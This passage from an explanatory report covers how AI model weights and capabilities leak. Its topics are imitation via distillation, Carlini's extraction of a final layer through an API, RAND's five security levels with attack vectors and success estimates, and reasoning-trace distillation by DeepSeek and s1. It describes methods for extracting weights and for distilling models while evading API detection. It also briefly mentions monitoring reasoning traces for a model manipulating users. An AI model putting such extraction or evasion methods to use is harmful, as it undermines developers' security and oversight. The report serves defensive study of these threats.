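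In one experiment that supports the opposite conclusion, the researchers had ChatGPT write 6,000 short factual questions and answers in the style of a benchmark called Natural Questions, then trained LLaMA on those alone. The table gives the percentage of benchmark questions answered correctly.

| Model | No imitation | Broad mixture of ChatGPT outputs | Narrow set of questions and answers |
|---|---|---|---|
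| LLaMA, 7 billion parameters | 17 | 10 | 22 |
| LLaMA, 13 billion parameters | 20 | 15 | 27 |
| ChatGPT | 31 | – | – |

Training on the narrow set closed almost two-thirds of the gap between the larger LLaMA and ChatGPT. Some of that gain may come from format, since the benchmark rewards short, exact answers like those that made up the narrow set. Gudibande and colleagues similarly blamed the decline after broad training partly on a mismatch between conversational data and the benchmarks. Even so, they concluded that copying a specific behaviour was far more feasible than copying everything. That should worry a developer whose rivals want one particular capability, such as programming.

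### The "no moat" memo and Orca

In an internal memo written in early April, a Google employee was far more impressed by the copies. Patel and Ahmad (2023) published the leaked memo on 4 May in *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"*, adding that they disagreed with it. Fortune (2023) identified the author as Luke Sernau, a senior engineer at Google.

Sernau argued that neither Google nor OpenAI had a moat, meaning a lasting advantage over competitors, because outsiders were improving small open models faster than the companies could improve large ones. His evidence was a timeline of the weeks after the LLaMA leak. People had run the model on a Raspberry Pi, an inexpensive hobbyist computer, and then at a practical speed on a MacBook. They had fine-tuned it in hours on a single consumer graphics card, using a method that changes only a small set of added weights. He thought that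 the best of these models were already largely indistinguishable from ChatGPT, and that secrecy was pointless while researchers kept leaving for competitors.

Sernau was right about how cheap it had become to adapt a model. His case that quality had caught up was weaker, because it relied on tests like Vicuna's, whose method he himself called suspect. He also cited Koala, a Berkeley model that users rated as good as or better than ChatGPT more than half the time. All seven of Koala's creators later co-wrote *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, which showed how misleading such ratings could be.

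In June 2023, Microsoft introduced Orca, a 13-billion-parameter LLaMA model trained on about five million answers from ChatGPT and one million from GPT-4, roughly a hundred times as many as Alpaca was trained on. Microsoft also prompted ChatGPT and GPT-4 to explain their answers step by step, a method similar to later distillation from reasoning traces. On BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning problems, Orca more than doubled Vicuna's score and matched ChatGPT's, but remained well behind GPT-4.

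Gudibande and colleagues had said that broad imitation would take far more and better data. Orca's results are consistent with that, but they suggest that the amount needed was smaller than the group feared, at least for reasoning problems of this type. Orca's developers also had an advantage over ordinary customers, since Microsoft was OpenAI's largest investor and ran OpenAI's models on its own cloud.

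### Recovering actual weights through an API

All of these projects produced a new model that behaved somewhat like its teacher, but none recovered any of the teacher's weights. Carlini and colleagues did recover a model's weights, though only a small part of them.

A language model's final layer multiplies a list of internal numbers by a table of weights to give every token in the vocabulary a score. The list is much shorter than the vocabulary, so the scores cannot vary independently. Similarly, a point on a flat sheet of paper held up in a room has three coordinates, but two numbers are enough to locate it on the sheet. Someone who saw enough of these points could work out that they all lay on a sheet. In the same way, Carlini and colleagues collected the scores for many different prompts and calculated the length of the list. The same calculation gave them the table of weights, except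 for a transformation that cannot be determined from the outputs.

With OpenAI's permission, the researchers used the attack to recover the entire final layer of two old, small models, ada and babbage, for $4 and $12. For two versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, which then powered the free ChatGPT, they found only the length of the hidden list, for $200 and $800. They estimated that recovering the full layer would cost $2,000 and $8,000, but did not do it, to keep the weights secure. OpenAI confirmed the lengths.

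The final layer is a small part of a model. In LLaMA, which has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, it makes up about 2 percent of the smallest version's parameters and 0.4 percent of the largest's. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extract the layers beneath it, so a thief who wanted the whole model would have to get the file. The researchers also saw no immediate practical use for the layer they had extracted, but OpenAI and Google changed their APIs to block the attack or make it more expensive.

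### What the evidence supported at the end of 2023

At that point, a well-informed reader could reasonably have believed that training on a few hundred dollars' worth of a chatbot's outputs would copy its manner, but not most of its knowledge or skill. Anyone hoping to match ChatGPT needed a better base model, and good base models were expensive. This supported the advice to guard the weights first, because stolen weights would give imitators the strong model they lacked.

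However, the evidence for that view came from weak student models. Gudibande and colleagues tested none above 13 billion parameters, collected their data in simple ways, and said that using the teacher model to give feedback during reinforcement learning might work better. They also concluded that if two groups had equally good base models, one could easily copy the behaviour of the other's product, and they considered imitation a "moderate concern" for companies.

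Nobody had published a test of the more dangerous case, in which a wealthy rival with its own strong base model collects millions of outputs on the subjects where it is behind. Orca and the Natural Questions experiment both suggested this might work. How much distillation mattered would therefore depend on how quickly rivals learned to pre-train good models, which was still hard to predict in 2023.

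## RAND's five security levels, 2023–2024

By late 2023, leading AI companies had promised to protect their weights, but they had no common way to describe how strong the protection was. "Good security" could mean keeping out an amateur hacker or a foreign intelligence agency. *Securing AI Model Weights*, which RAND issued as an interim report in October 2023 and in final form in May 2024, offered a scale. Sella Nevo and five co-authors sorted attackers into five classes by their resources, defined five security levels, SL1 to SL5, and listed the measures a company would need to stop each class.

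### How RAND built the scale

RAND relied mainly on interviews with 32 experts. Fourteen held senior posts at frontier AI companies, eight of them in security. The rest were six government security specialists, six people from the security industry, four independent AI experts who had worked at frontier developers, and two specialists in insider threats. Some of the people behind the earlier advice were involved again. Jason Clinton of Anthropic was among the experts, and Holden Karnofsky and Lennart Heim helped with editing, review or strategy. The government specialists mattered most for the upper levels, because little is publicly known about the most advanced state hacking.

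With the experts' help, RAND compiled a list of attack vectors, or ways for an attacker to get closer to the weights. RAND included a vector if someone had already used it in the real world, if most of the experts who commented thought it new but likely, or if several experts vouched for cases that were not public. The interim report had about 40 vectors, according to VentureBeat, and the final report had 38, in nine categories. The table gives one of RAND's examples for each category.

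| Category | Example |
|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | Attackers got into LastPass, a password manager, through old media software on an employee's home computer. A fix had existed for more than two years. |
| Misusing existing logins | An attacker broke into Uber in 2022 by sending deceptive messages to selected staff. |
| Undermining the system that controls access | The SolarWinds hackers forged the digital tokens that Microsoft's cloud accepts as proof of identity. |
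| Going around the main defences | A Heathrow Airport employee dropped a USB stick in the street with unencrypted security plans on it. |
| Attacking AI software or models | Someone slipped a malicious package into a pre-release version of PyTorch, which many AI developers use. |
| Reaching protected data or networks | The CIA listened to an Egyptian cipher machine from an office below the embassy. |
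| Getting physical access | Thieves posing as night cleaners attached devices that record keystrokes to computers at a London bank. |
| Going through suppliers | Attackers reached the retailer Target's customer data through its heating and air-conditioning contractor. |
| Recruiting or pressuring people | Ana Montes spied for Cuba from inside American intelligence for over a decade. |

None of these attackers wanted a model's weights. RAND knew of only one clear case of a leading model leaking permanently, LLaMA, and one arguable case, a model from the French company Mistral in January 2024. The list is still good evidence that these attacks could work on an AI company, which uses much the same laptops, cloud services and contractors as everyone else. But it gives little indication of how often anyone tries to steal a model.

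### Five classes of attacker

RAND described each class by the size of a typical operation. Each security level takes its number from the class it should stop.

| Level | Attackers | Comparable operation | Budget, up to |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person with limited expertise, for several days | $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | One capable person, for several weeks | $10,000 |
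| SL3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, for several months | $1 million |
| SL4 | Leading state hacking groups, in their standard operations | 100 specialists, for a year | $10 million |
| SL5 | The most capable states, in their top-priority operations | 1,000 specialists, for years | $1 billion |

RAND put insiders in the third class, even though they do not need a million dollars, because stopping them costs about as much as stopping a crime syndicate. The most capable states can run more than 100 operations of the fourth class every year, but only a handful of the fifth.

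The experts then estimated how likely a single operation was to succeed with each attack. The table shows some of the results, in percent.

| Attack | Amateur | Professional | Syndicate or insider | State, standard | State, top priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deceiving staff to get a login | 40–60 | 60–80 | Over 80 | Over 80 | Over 80 |
| Finding a poorly guarded copy of the data | 20–40 | 20–40 | 40–60 | Over 80 | Over 80 |
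| Bribing or persuading an employee | Up to 20 | Up to 20 | 60–80 | 60–80 | Over 80 |
| Getting an agent hired | Up to 20 | Up to 20 | Up to 20 | 40–60 | Over 80 |
| Calculating the weights from outputs | Up to 20 | Up to 20 | Up to 20 | 20–40 | 40–60 |
| Distillation | Up to 20 | Up to 20 | 20–40 | 20–40 | 40–60 |

RAND asked the experts to imagine an average technology company with roughly SL1 security. An attack counted as a success if it brought the attacker closer to the weights, so the scores are not the chances of stealing a model. Most experts commented on only a minority of the attacks, and the scores are rough averages of their opinions. Repeated attempts also raise the chance of success. If three independent operations each had a 30 percent chance, the chance that at least one would succeed would be about 66 percent.

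### What changes from one level to the next

A company meets much of SL1 by using recent devices and a reputable cloud provider. It also encrypts the weights, logs who uses them, requires staff to use two-factor authentication and installs software updates within about two weeks. RAND advised companies at this stage to buy standard security products rather than build their own, which would probably introduce more flaws than they fixed.

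SL2 mostly means applying basic security practices everywhere. The weights stay on servers and off laptops, staff log in with physical security keys, and an outside company tests the defences. Researchers can still make extra copies of the weights if each copy meets the rules. SL2 does not cover insiders, whom RAND considered one of the biggest risks for a company at that level.

SL3 changes how researchers work, because the company keeps the weights in a few central places and restricts who can copy them. RAND suggested letting no more than 20 people authorise or make copies, and no more than 50 work directly with the weights in an isolated room. Everyone else would use a hardened interface, meaning software that runs or trains the model without revealing the weights. Such an interface is hard to design, because even a tool that shows a researcher one weight at a time could be run repeatedly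 to extract the whole model.

Another option at SL3 is to let researchers run any code on a secure server but limit how much data can leave it. RAND gave the example of a gigabyte a month for each researcher. At that rate, one thief would need 83 years to remove a one-terabyte model. However, a model compressed to four bits per weight still works fairly well, and part of a model might be enough to be dangerous. RAND therefore advised companies to assume that a thief needs no more than a tenth of the file. One thief would then take about eight years, but 50 people pooling their allowances would take two months. A limit on total output is therefore more important than the personal allowance, and RAND suggested setting it at around 1 percent of the weights per year.

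SL3 also requires an insider threat programme. The company checks the background of every employee, screens those with access to the weights every six months, and teaches everyone to report suspicious behaviour. RAND cited an American defence study of employees convicted of taking data, which found that colleagues had noticed something worrying before the arrest in almost 40 percent of cases. Two people have to approve any change to sensitive code. The company also needs two independent layers of security, each strong enough to hold if the other fails completely.

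At SL4, the company no longer relies on ordinary software and general-purpose hardware to protect the weights. It keeps them on physically separate machines, connected to the outside by cables or devices that can carry only a limited amount of data. It also uses confidential computing. Ordinary encryption protects a file in storage and in transit, but a computer has to decrypt the file to use it, and an attacker who controls the computer can copy it then. With confidential computing, the chip decrypts the weights inside a sealed-off area that runs only approved code and releases only the model's answer. The experts overwhelmingly supported confidential computing, although RAND noted that in mid-2024 the technology was not ready for production and the versions for AI chips did not protect against physical attacks.

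SL4 requires a security team of about 100 people that can veto product decisions. Anyone with direct access to the weights must pass vetting that RAND modelled on the American programme for staff who handle nuclear weapons. The number of independent security layers rises to four.

SL5 puts training, and any research that requires direct access to the weights, on a network with no connection to the outside world. No more than 50 gigabytes could leave it each month by any means, including on paper. Customers cannot use a model on such a network, so RAND proposed running the copies that serve them on a device that would store the weights but be physically unable to output them. Companies already protect cryptographic keys in a similar way, but RAND knew of no such device for AI models. SL5 also calls for armed guards, frequent inspections for hidden equipment, bodyguards for senior staff, eight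 independent layers of security, and a rule that nobody, however senior, works with the system alone.

RAND did not intend the levels as a formal standard and did not grade individual companies. In 2026, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues adapted the approach to training methods.

### What was urgent, and what needed governments

RAND named eight urgent priorities that AI companies had not yet fully put in place:

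- a security plan that covers every likely way of stealing the weights
- a small number of central, monitored places for all copies of the weights
- fewer people with access
- hardened interfaces
- insider threat programmes
- several layers of defence
- realistic tests by skilled outside teams
- confidential computing

It thought companies could do most of this within about a year if they made it a priority. Confidential computing would be the hardest.

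Tracking all copies of the weights had ranked fairly low in the GovAI survey a year earlier, but RAND treated control of the copies as a precondition for many other security measures, because limiting access to one copy does little good if a researcher has left another on a forgotten server.

Protection against the most capable states could take much longer, perhaps five years. The slow parts would be the physical limits on data leaving the building, the special device for running models, and the isolated networks for training and research. RAND wanted this work to begin soon because it was unclear whether companies would do it without outside encouragement.

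RAND wrote that SL5 was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from the national security community. The study did not cover government policy, but its SL5 measures imply several kinds of help. Security agencies would recommend trustworthy suppliers of hardware and software, advise on tamper-proof equipment, and explain how to protect a site to the level of one that holds top-secret material. Senior staff would get counterintelligence support. The company would not need formal government accreditation.

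This assumes that the government is on the company's side. When RAND assessed state attackers, it mostly considered a foreign country trying to steal the weights in secret. It warned that weights would be much harder to protect in a country whose intelligence services operate against domestic targets.

### Would SL5 stop distillation?

RAND's study covered "theft, copying, or mimicry" of the weights but excluded the misuse of legitimate APIs. A customer who distils a model mimics it by misusing a legitimate API, so distillation does not fit neatly into the five security levels.

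Two of the 38 vectors use only the model's outputs. The first is model extraction, in which an attacker calculates the weights, as Carlini and colleagues did for the final layer of two small OpenAI models. RAND wrote that experts' views on whether this could work for a whole model ranged from "very easy to obviously infeasible". The second is distillation, which RAND counted because it can produce a model that works much like the original. RAND also pointed to newer distillation techniques, such as training on a teacher model's explanations, as Microsoft had done with Orca.

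The low scores for distillation are hard to interpret. RAND gave amateurs at most a 20 percent chance of success, yet the Alpaca team had already made a passable imitation of an OpenAI model for under $600, within an amateur's $1,000 budget. The experts presumably had a much closer copy in mind. RAND's test of whether an attack brings someone closer to obtaining the weights is also poorly suited to distillation, which doesn't require them.

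The scale includes some defences against distillation. At SL3, the company blocks queries that seem to be part of a distillation attempt and may suspend the account. It also looks for patterns across accounts, in case an attacker has opened many under false names, and limits how fast each account can use the model. RAND estimated that at 100 tokens per second, an attacker would probably need months to extract all the weights. At that rate, a single account could collect 150 million tokens, the largest dataset that Gudibande and colleagues used, in about 17 days.

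One interface that RAND considered acceptable at SL3 can also return the model's logits, which would give a distiller the soft targets that Hinton and colleagues trained on. At SL4, the company makes small random changes to outputs and blocks those that appear to result from malicious activity. SL5 adds only a rule that the model's running time must not depend on its weights, which is meant to stop anyone from inferring the weights from delays and does nothing against distillation.

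A company that adopted every SL5 measure but still sold access to its model would therefore be exposed to a customer who trained another model on the outputs. It might catch someone who sent millions of similar queries, but it would have much more trouble catching someone whose questions looked ordinary, because answers that help an honest customer are also useful as training examples. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, similarly says that abuse is hard to detect when people collect reasoning traces, because each of the common methods also has harmless uses.

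RAND acknowledged that its proposed device for running models would not prevent abuse of legitimate APIs, and it considered AI-specific defences less reliable than most of the others. A company could prevent such abuse completely only by denying customers access to the model.

One could fairly read the definition of SL5 as excluding such a company, since SL5 should defeat most top-priority state operations and distillation is on the list of attacks. On that reading, a company could complete the entire SL5 checklist and still not be at SL5.

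### Whether anyone could keep out a determined state

The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2, and differed only over details of SL3. They disagreed much more about the highest levels. Some told RAND the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker. Others said no system could ever significantly hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state.

Past breaches support the pessimists. In *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*, an August 2024 podcast interview with Luisa Rodriguez of 80,000 Hours, Nevo said that Iran's secret nuclear programme and most American national security agencies had failed to prevent break-ins. Isolating a network does not always protect it either. According to press accounts that RAND cited, the people behind the Stuxnet sabotage of an Iranian nuclear plant set up several front companies to get one mechanic inside with a USB stick. One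 expert told RAND that supposedly isolated government networks had unintended contact with the outside about 300 times a year.

RAND conceded that off-the-shelf products could not yet defend an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state. It also defined SL5 cautiously. A system at any of the first four levels "can likely thwart" its attackers, whereas one at SL5 only "could plausibly be claimed to" thwart most of them. Still, RAND thought SL5 was worth working towards. It left out measures that needed new scientific research or might prove impossible, and it expected the eight layers to hold up against attackers who regularly find unknown flaws.

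As a precedent, RAND cited certificate authorities, which issue the certificates websites use to prove their identity. They keep their most important keys in secure hardware while serving the whole internet. The precedent is more encouraging about preventing theft than preventing misuse. In 2011, an attacker got into the account of a reseller for Comodo, a certificate authority, and could then issue false certificates without stealing the key. Someone distilling a model likewise uses the service without stealing the weights.

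Public evidence cannot settle the argument. Many of the national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the top state operations they knew about had never become public. If they are right, the lack of known thefts is not very reassuring, but outsiders cannot check the claim.

Even if the pessimists are right about SL5, the lower levels are useful. SL3 would stop most criminals and insiders. SL4 would force a state to use one of its few top-priority operations for the theft instead of one of a hundred routine ones. This is close to what Karnofsky hoped for in 2023, when he argued that companies could at least make theft difficult and unreliable.

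### The cost to research

At SL4 and SL5, the most controversial measures were those that would most disrupt productivity, collaboration and company culture. Experts disagreed in particular about how many people should have access to the weights. Some told RAND that the weights could not be secure unless access was cut to perhaps a few dozen people, while others thought such a cut unnecessary, unworkable or unjustified. RAND argued that better interfaces would ease the conflict, since most people who use a model do not need to read its weights.

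That is a good answer for many engineers but a weaker one for interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside a model. RAND noted that popular software for debugging and interpretability research gives users full access to the weights, so it would break the rules even at SL3. Strict security could therefore slow some research that makes AI safer. Writers such as Karnofsky wanted careful companies to stay ahead mainly so that there would be time for this kind of work.

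Experts also disagreed sharply about limits on output. Some considered them extremely useful and nearly painless, while others thought they would not work and would badly hurt legitimate users. For SL4, RAND suggested that the data a protected site sends out each year might be limited to about 5 percent of the size of the weights. For a one-terabyte model, that is 50 gigabytes, or roughly 8 billion words of English. A service that produced 1,000 words a day for each of a million users would reach the limit in just over a week. A company could run several protected sites, each with a copy of the model, but that would cost more and create more places to guard.

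RAND did not claim that every model needed this much protection, and it acknowledged a lively debate about whether some needed any. It advised companies to choose a level according to how dangerous the model was, how much it mattered to national security or competitiveness, and whether people could already get similar capabilities elsewhere. The availability of similar capabilities could change quickly, and a company might spend five years preparing for SL5 only to find that its rivals had comparable models by then.

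## Reasoning models and DeepSeek-R1, 2024–2025

On 12 September 2024, OpenAI announced o1, a model that writes a long reasoning trace before it answers. According to OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), o1 learned through reinforcement learning to break problems into steps, correct its mistakes and try another approach when one failed. On the 2024 AIME, a mathematics contest for strong American high-school students, o1 solved 74 percent of the problems, compared with 9 percent for GPT-4o.

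A reasoning model like o1 writes thousands of words of working before it answers, far more than the chatbots whose outputs were used to train copies in 2023. Anyone who could collect that working could train another model on it.

### What a trace gives the student

*DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, includes a sample of the company's own training data. The problem takes n positive numbers a₁ to aₙ that add up to 17, and defines Sₙ as the smallest possible value of

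Σₖ √((2k − 1)² + aₖ²)

For exactly one n, Sₙ is a whole number. The answer is n = 12.

A student model trained only on the answer "12" learns one fact about one problem, while the trace also shows how to reach that answer. In the trace, the model treats each term as the long side of a right-angled triangle and uses calculus to find that Sₙ = √(n⁴ + 289). It checks this result because it looks too simple. It then sets Sₙ equal to a whole number m, rewrites the equation as (m − n²)(m + n²) = 289, tries the factors of 289, and confirms that n = 12 gives exactly 145. Most of these steps would also help with other problems.

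The student learns by the method that Kim and Rush used for translation, which reduces

L = −Σₜ ln q(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

where x is the question, yₜ is the teacher's token number t, and q is the probability the student gave that token after seeing everything before it. If the teacher's text is just "12", the sum has one or two terms. DeepSeek's mathematical examples averaged about 6,100 tokens, so each one corrected the student thousands of times, although many tokens are easy to predict and teach it little. In RL on problems like these, by contrast, the model writes an entire solution and the score mainly reflects whether the final answer was right.

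Hiding reasoning traces reduces what a distiller can get from a model, but the answers alone still have some value because reinforcement learning needs correct answers to score attempts against.

### Why OpenAI hid o1's traces

OpenAI published o1's full traces for a few example problems. Customers got only a summary, which a model wrote.

One of OpenAI's reasons was safety. The company hoped to monitor traces for signs that a model was, for example, manipulating a user. It thought this would work only if the model could write freely, so it did not want to train the traces to follow its content rules or please users. It also did not want to show customers traces without that training. OpenAI also cited user experience and "competitive advantage", and admitted that the decision had disadvantages.

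In *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models*, the software developer Simon Willison took "competitive advantage" to mean stopping others from training on reasoning that OpenAI had paid to develop. He disliked the policy because developers who build on a model want to see how it handled a complicated prompt.

OpenAI's safety reason for hiding the reasoning traces seems to have been sincere. Its *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reported that monitoring traces can be far more effective than monitoring only what a model does and says. But OpenAI could have read the traces whether or not customers saw them, so monitoring justifies hiding them only if showing them would have pushed the company to make them presentable. Protection against distillation is a more direct reason to hide them.

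Other developers later adopted the same policy. Google's API still returned a Gemini model's traces when Stanford researchers collected tens of thousands of them for a paper published in January 2025. By September 2026, GPT, Claude and Gemini models all returned summaries instead, according to *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues, 2026). The paper's tests showed that even summaries can help a distiller.

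### DeepSeek's distillation experiment

DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1, in January 2025. R1 solved 79.8 percent of the 2024 AIME problems, compared with 79.2 percent for the December 2024 version of o1. R1 was open-weight, so anyone could generate as many full reasoning traces as their computers allowed. After that, hiding o1's traces protected OpenAI much less, at least from developers who only wanted to match o1.

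DeepSeek demonstrated this by distilling its own model. It fine-tuned six smaller open-weight models on about 800,000 examples. Four of the models came from the Qwen family, made by the Chinese company Alibaba, and two from Meta's Llama family.

About 600,000 examples involved reasoning, mostly in mathematics and programming. An intermediate version of R1 generated several solutions to each problem, and DeepSeek kept only those that were correct and readable. The other 200,000 examples covered tasks such as writing, translation and factual questions, and some came from the training data of an earlier DeepSeek model, V3. The full set contained about 4.3 billion tokens, almost 30 times as many as Gudibande and colleagues had used in their largest test. DeepSeek put the cost of the computing time needed to create it at $10,000.

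DeepSeek did not use RL to train the students. For comparison, it also trained the same 32-billion-parameter Qwen model by RL alone for more than 10,000 steps, with 512 attempts at each step, or over five million in total.

The table shows the percentage of problems each model solved. MATH-500 contains competition problems, GPQA Diamond contains doctoral-level science questions, and LiveCodeBench contains problems from programming contests.

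| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 9.3 | 74.6 | 49.9 | 32.9 |
| Qwen 1.5B, distilled | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |
| Qwen 7B, distilled | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| Llama 8B, distilled | 50.4 | 89.1 | 49.0 | 39.6 |
| Qwen 14B, distilled | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 | 53.1 |
| Qwen 32B, distilled | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| Qwen 32B, RL alone | 47.0 | 91.6 | 55.0 | 40.2 |
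| Llama 70B, distilled | 70.0 | 94.5 | 65.2 | 57.5 |
| R1 | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 | 65.9 |

The distilled 32-billion-parameter model outscored the RL version on every test, by almost 26 points on AIME. The RL version was a reasonable baseline, since it roughly matched QwQ-32B-Preview, Alibaba's own reasoning model of the same size.

DeepSeek concluded that small models gain more from distillation from a strong teacher than from compute-intensive RL of their own. Its early attempts at RL on models with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters had not meaningfully improved their AIME results, whereas distillation worked even on a model with 1.5 billion. DeepSeek added that going beyond the best existing models might still require stronger base models and more RL. All six distilled models scored below R1 on every test in the table.

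Javaheri and colleagues found nearly the reverse. They trained several models on the same mathematics questions, using either RL or distillation, and RL did better in all but one case. A likely explanation for the disagreement is that R1 was a much stronger teacher than their main one, which had 14 billion parameters.

Distillation followed by RL performed best, although limited resources restricted the tests to models with up to 3 billion parameters. Distillation increased the number of problems a student could solve given many attempts, and RL then made it more likely to succeed on the first. DeepSeek had also expected RL to improve its distilled models considerably, but left this for others to try. The scores of those models therefore probably understate what a rival with the resources for both distillation and RL could achieve.

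### A thousand examples from Gemini

Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) showed in *s1* that a student model might need far fewer examples. The Stanford-led team collected about 59,000 questions from 16 sources and used Google's API to get a Gemini reasoning trace and answer for each. They discarded questions that either of two Qwen models could already answer, and chose 1,000 of the rest across 50 subjects, favouring those with longer traces.

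Fine-tuning a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on these examples took 26 minutes on 16 GPUs. The Qwen model solved 8 of the 30 problems on the 2024 AIME before this training and 15 afterwards, while the Gemini teacher solved 18. The fine-tuned model solved two more with a technique that did not depend on Gemini. Whenever it began to end its reasoning too early, the researchers added the word "Wait" to its trace, which often made it check its work. In one example, the model first counted two r's in "raspberry", then recounted after the "Wait" and found three.

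Training on 1,000 examples selected at random, or only for length or variety, gave much worse results than training on the 1,000 carefully chosen ones. Training on all 59,000 gave little improvement over the chosen 1,000.

Collecting a small dataset is also harder to detect. At 100 tokens per second, the rate RAND used in its estimates, a single account would need over 16 months to collect as much text as DeepSeek's dataset contains, but only 15 hours to collect a thousand examples of the same average length. A developer looking for unusually heavy use might catch the larger collection but would have little reason to notice the smaller one.

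The larger dataset still produced a better model. DeepSeek's distilled Qwen model, which was the same size as s1, scored 72.6 percent on AIME, while s1 scored 56.7 percent even with the "Wait" trick. Muennighoff and colleagues did not know whether 1,000 examples could ever be enough to match it.

### What the results changed, and what they left open

Student models trained in 2023 to imitate ChatGPT across a broad range of tasks copied its style without scoring higher on tests. The student models of 2025 improved greatly on difficult tests with definite answers, and crowd workers' preference for a confident tone could not explain those gains. The claim that copies learn only style therefore no longer held as a general rule.

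Gudibande and colleagues' explanation, that fine-tuning mostly draws on knowledge from pre-training, held up better and fits s1 well. An automated grader judged only 53.6 percent of the Gemini answers in the s1 training set to be correct, so the student can't have improved mainly by absorbing correct mathematics. Muennighoff and colleagues deliberately kept the wrong answers because they wanted the student to learn the process of reasoning. In a sense, the student learned a style of working rather than a tone of voice, which let it make better use of its knowledge from pre-training.

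Distillation seems to have transferred knowledge less well than mathematical ability. DeepSeek's smallest student model comfortably beat GPT-4o at mathematics but trailed it by 16 points on the science questions in GPQA Diamond. If Muennighoff and colleagues' scores for the standard Qwen model are a fair baseline, distillation closed about 86 percent of the 32-billion-parameter student's gap to R1 on the AIME mathematics exam, but only 58 percent on GPQA Diamond.

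Base models had also improved since 2023, so it is hard to say how much of the students' performance came from the traces. The base model clearly mattered, since the 32-billion-parameter Qwen student did about as well as a Llama student more than twice its size. The 32-billion-parameter Qwen base model also reached 47 percent on AIME through RL alone, so it could gain much of the ability without a teacher. DeepSeek did not repeat its experiment with only the answers, or with a base model as weak as the original LLaMA. Either test would have helped separate the two causes.

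DeepSeek reported its distilled students' results on mathematics, contest programming and multiple-choice science, but not on long software projects, writing or recall of obscure facts. Mathematics and programming are the subjects where it is easiest to check a reasoning trace's answer before using it for training. DeepSeek also acknowledged that its filters could miss reworded test questions, so older benchmarks might have leaked into the training data. R1 itself scored 75 percent on AIME 2025, which came out after its training, nearly matching its score on the 2024 exam. DeepSeek did not report AIME 2025 results for the distilled students.

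Above all, this was a company training small models on the full reasoning traces of its own large one, with nobody trying to stop it. Neither paper tested the case of a serious rival, which would want to improve an already large model using a somewhat better teacher whose owner hid the traces and might close the rival's accounts.

### Did DeepSeek distil OpenAI's models?

R1's release caused a sharp fall in the American stock market. The model was also cheap to develop. According to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, DeepSeek later said that turning its base model into R1 cost $294,000, on top of roughly $6 million for the base model. Media reports in January 2025 suggested that researchers at OpenAI thought DeepSeek had trained R1 on the outputs of OpenAI's models. Scientific American's account of the accusation includes no usage records or matching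 text that an outsider could check.

DeepSeek could not have copied o1's full reasoning traces through an ordinary account, because OpenAI did not show them. It could still have collected o1's answers and summaries, or step-by-step explanations from older models, like those Microsoft used to train Orca. DeepSeek wrote that it took o1's scores from official reports because the o1 API was hard to reach from mainland China. That is weak evidence against the accusation, since a company set on distillation could disguise its location.

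DeepSeek gave its main reply in September 2025, when Nature published a peer-reviewed version of its R1 paper, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025). The company told the journal's referees that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models.

The paper traced R1's reasoning to an earlier DeepSeek model, R1-Zero. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero by RL alone, without worked examples, and its AIME score rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent. R1-Zero then wrote the first reasoning examples for R1, and human annotators and DeepSeek's V3 model made them more readable. If this account is accurate, DeepSeek did not need OpenAI's reasoning traces.

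DeepSeek built R1 from V3's base model, which it had trained on web pages and e-books. Some of the pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, and *DeepSeek-R1* acknowledged that the base model might have gained knowledge from those models indirectly. The paper denied that the company had deliberately added OpenAI's outputs in the final phase of pre-training. The base model's data ended in July 2024, two months before o1 appeared, so those pages could have included answers from GPT-4 but not from o1.

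To test whether reinforcement learning could work without exposure to o1, DeepSeek applied it to a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model released in August 2024, before o1 came out. The model reached 22.3 percent on AIME 2024, compared with 7.9 percent for Alibaba's fine-tuned version. This supports DeepSeek's claim about the method, but it cannot show what data R1 was trained on.

One denial concerned reasoning examples and the other pre-training. Neither covered the fine-tuning data for V3, some of which DeepSeek reused in R1.

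Outside experts mostly found the reply credible. Huan Sun of Ohio State University told Nature that the reply was as convincing as any publication could make it. Lewis Tunstall of the AI company Hugging Face, one of the referees, said he could not be completely sure R1 had not learned from OpenAI's examples, but that other laboratories' attempts to replicate R1 suggested the method was good enough without them. Another referee, Subbarao Kambhampati of Arizona State University, told Science News (*A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models*) that DeepSeek had "basically showed its hand" by submitting to peer review.

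Replication can show that DeepSeek did not need OpenAI's outputs, but it cannot rule out that DeepSeek used them. Settling the question would require DeepSeek's full training data, which the company has not published, or OpenAI's records of who used its API. Neither side's account involves stolen weights. OpenAI's account implies that DeepSeek caught up partly by using OpenAI's products, while DeepSeek's implies that it worked out a training method for itself. The allegations resurfaced in 2026.

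## How training methods and staff moved between developers, 2023–2026

DeepSeek said in its defence that it had worked out a reasoning method for itself. Developers also learn methods from published papers, models that others release, and researchers who used to work elsewhere. A company cannot stop any of this by guarding its weights or monitoring its API.

### From o1 to R1 in 130 days

OpenAI released a preview of o1 on 12 September 2024, and DeepSeek released R1 130 days later, on 20 January 2025. Competitors learned from OpenAI's announcement that it had trained o1 with large-scale reinforcement learning (RL), and that the model's scores kept rising with more RL and with more time spent on each problem. OpenAI did not describe its algorithm, its training problems or how it scored attempts.

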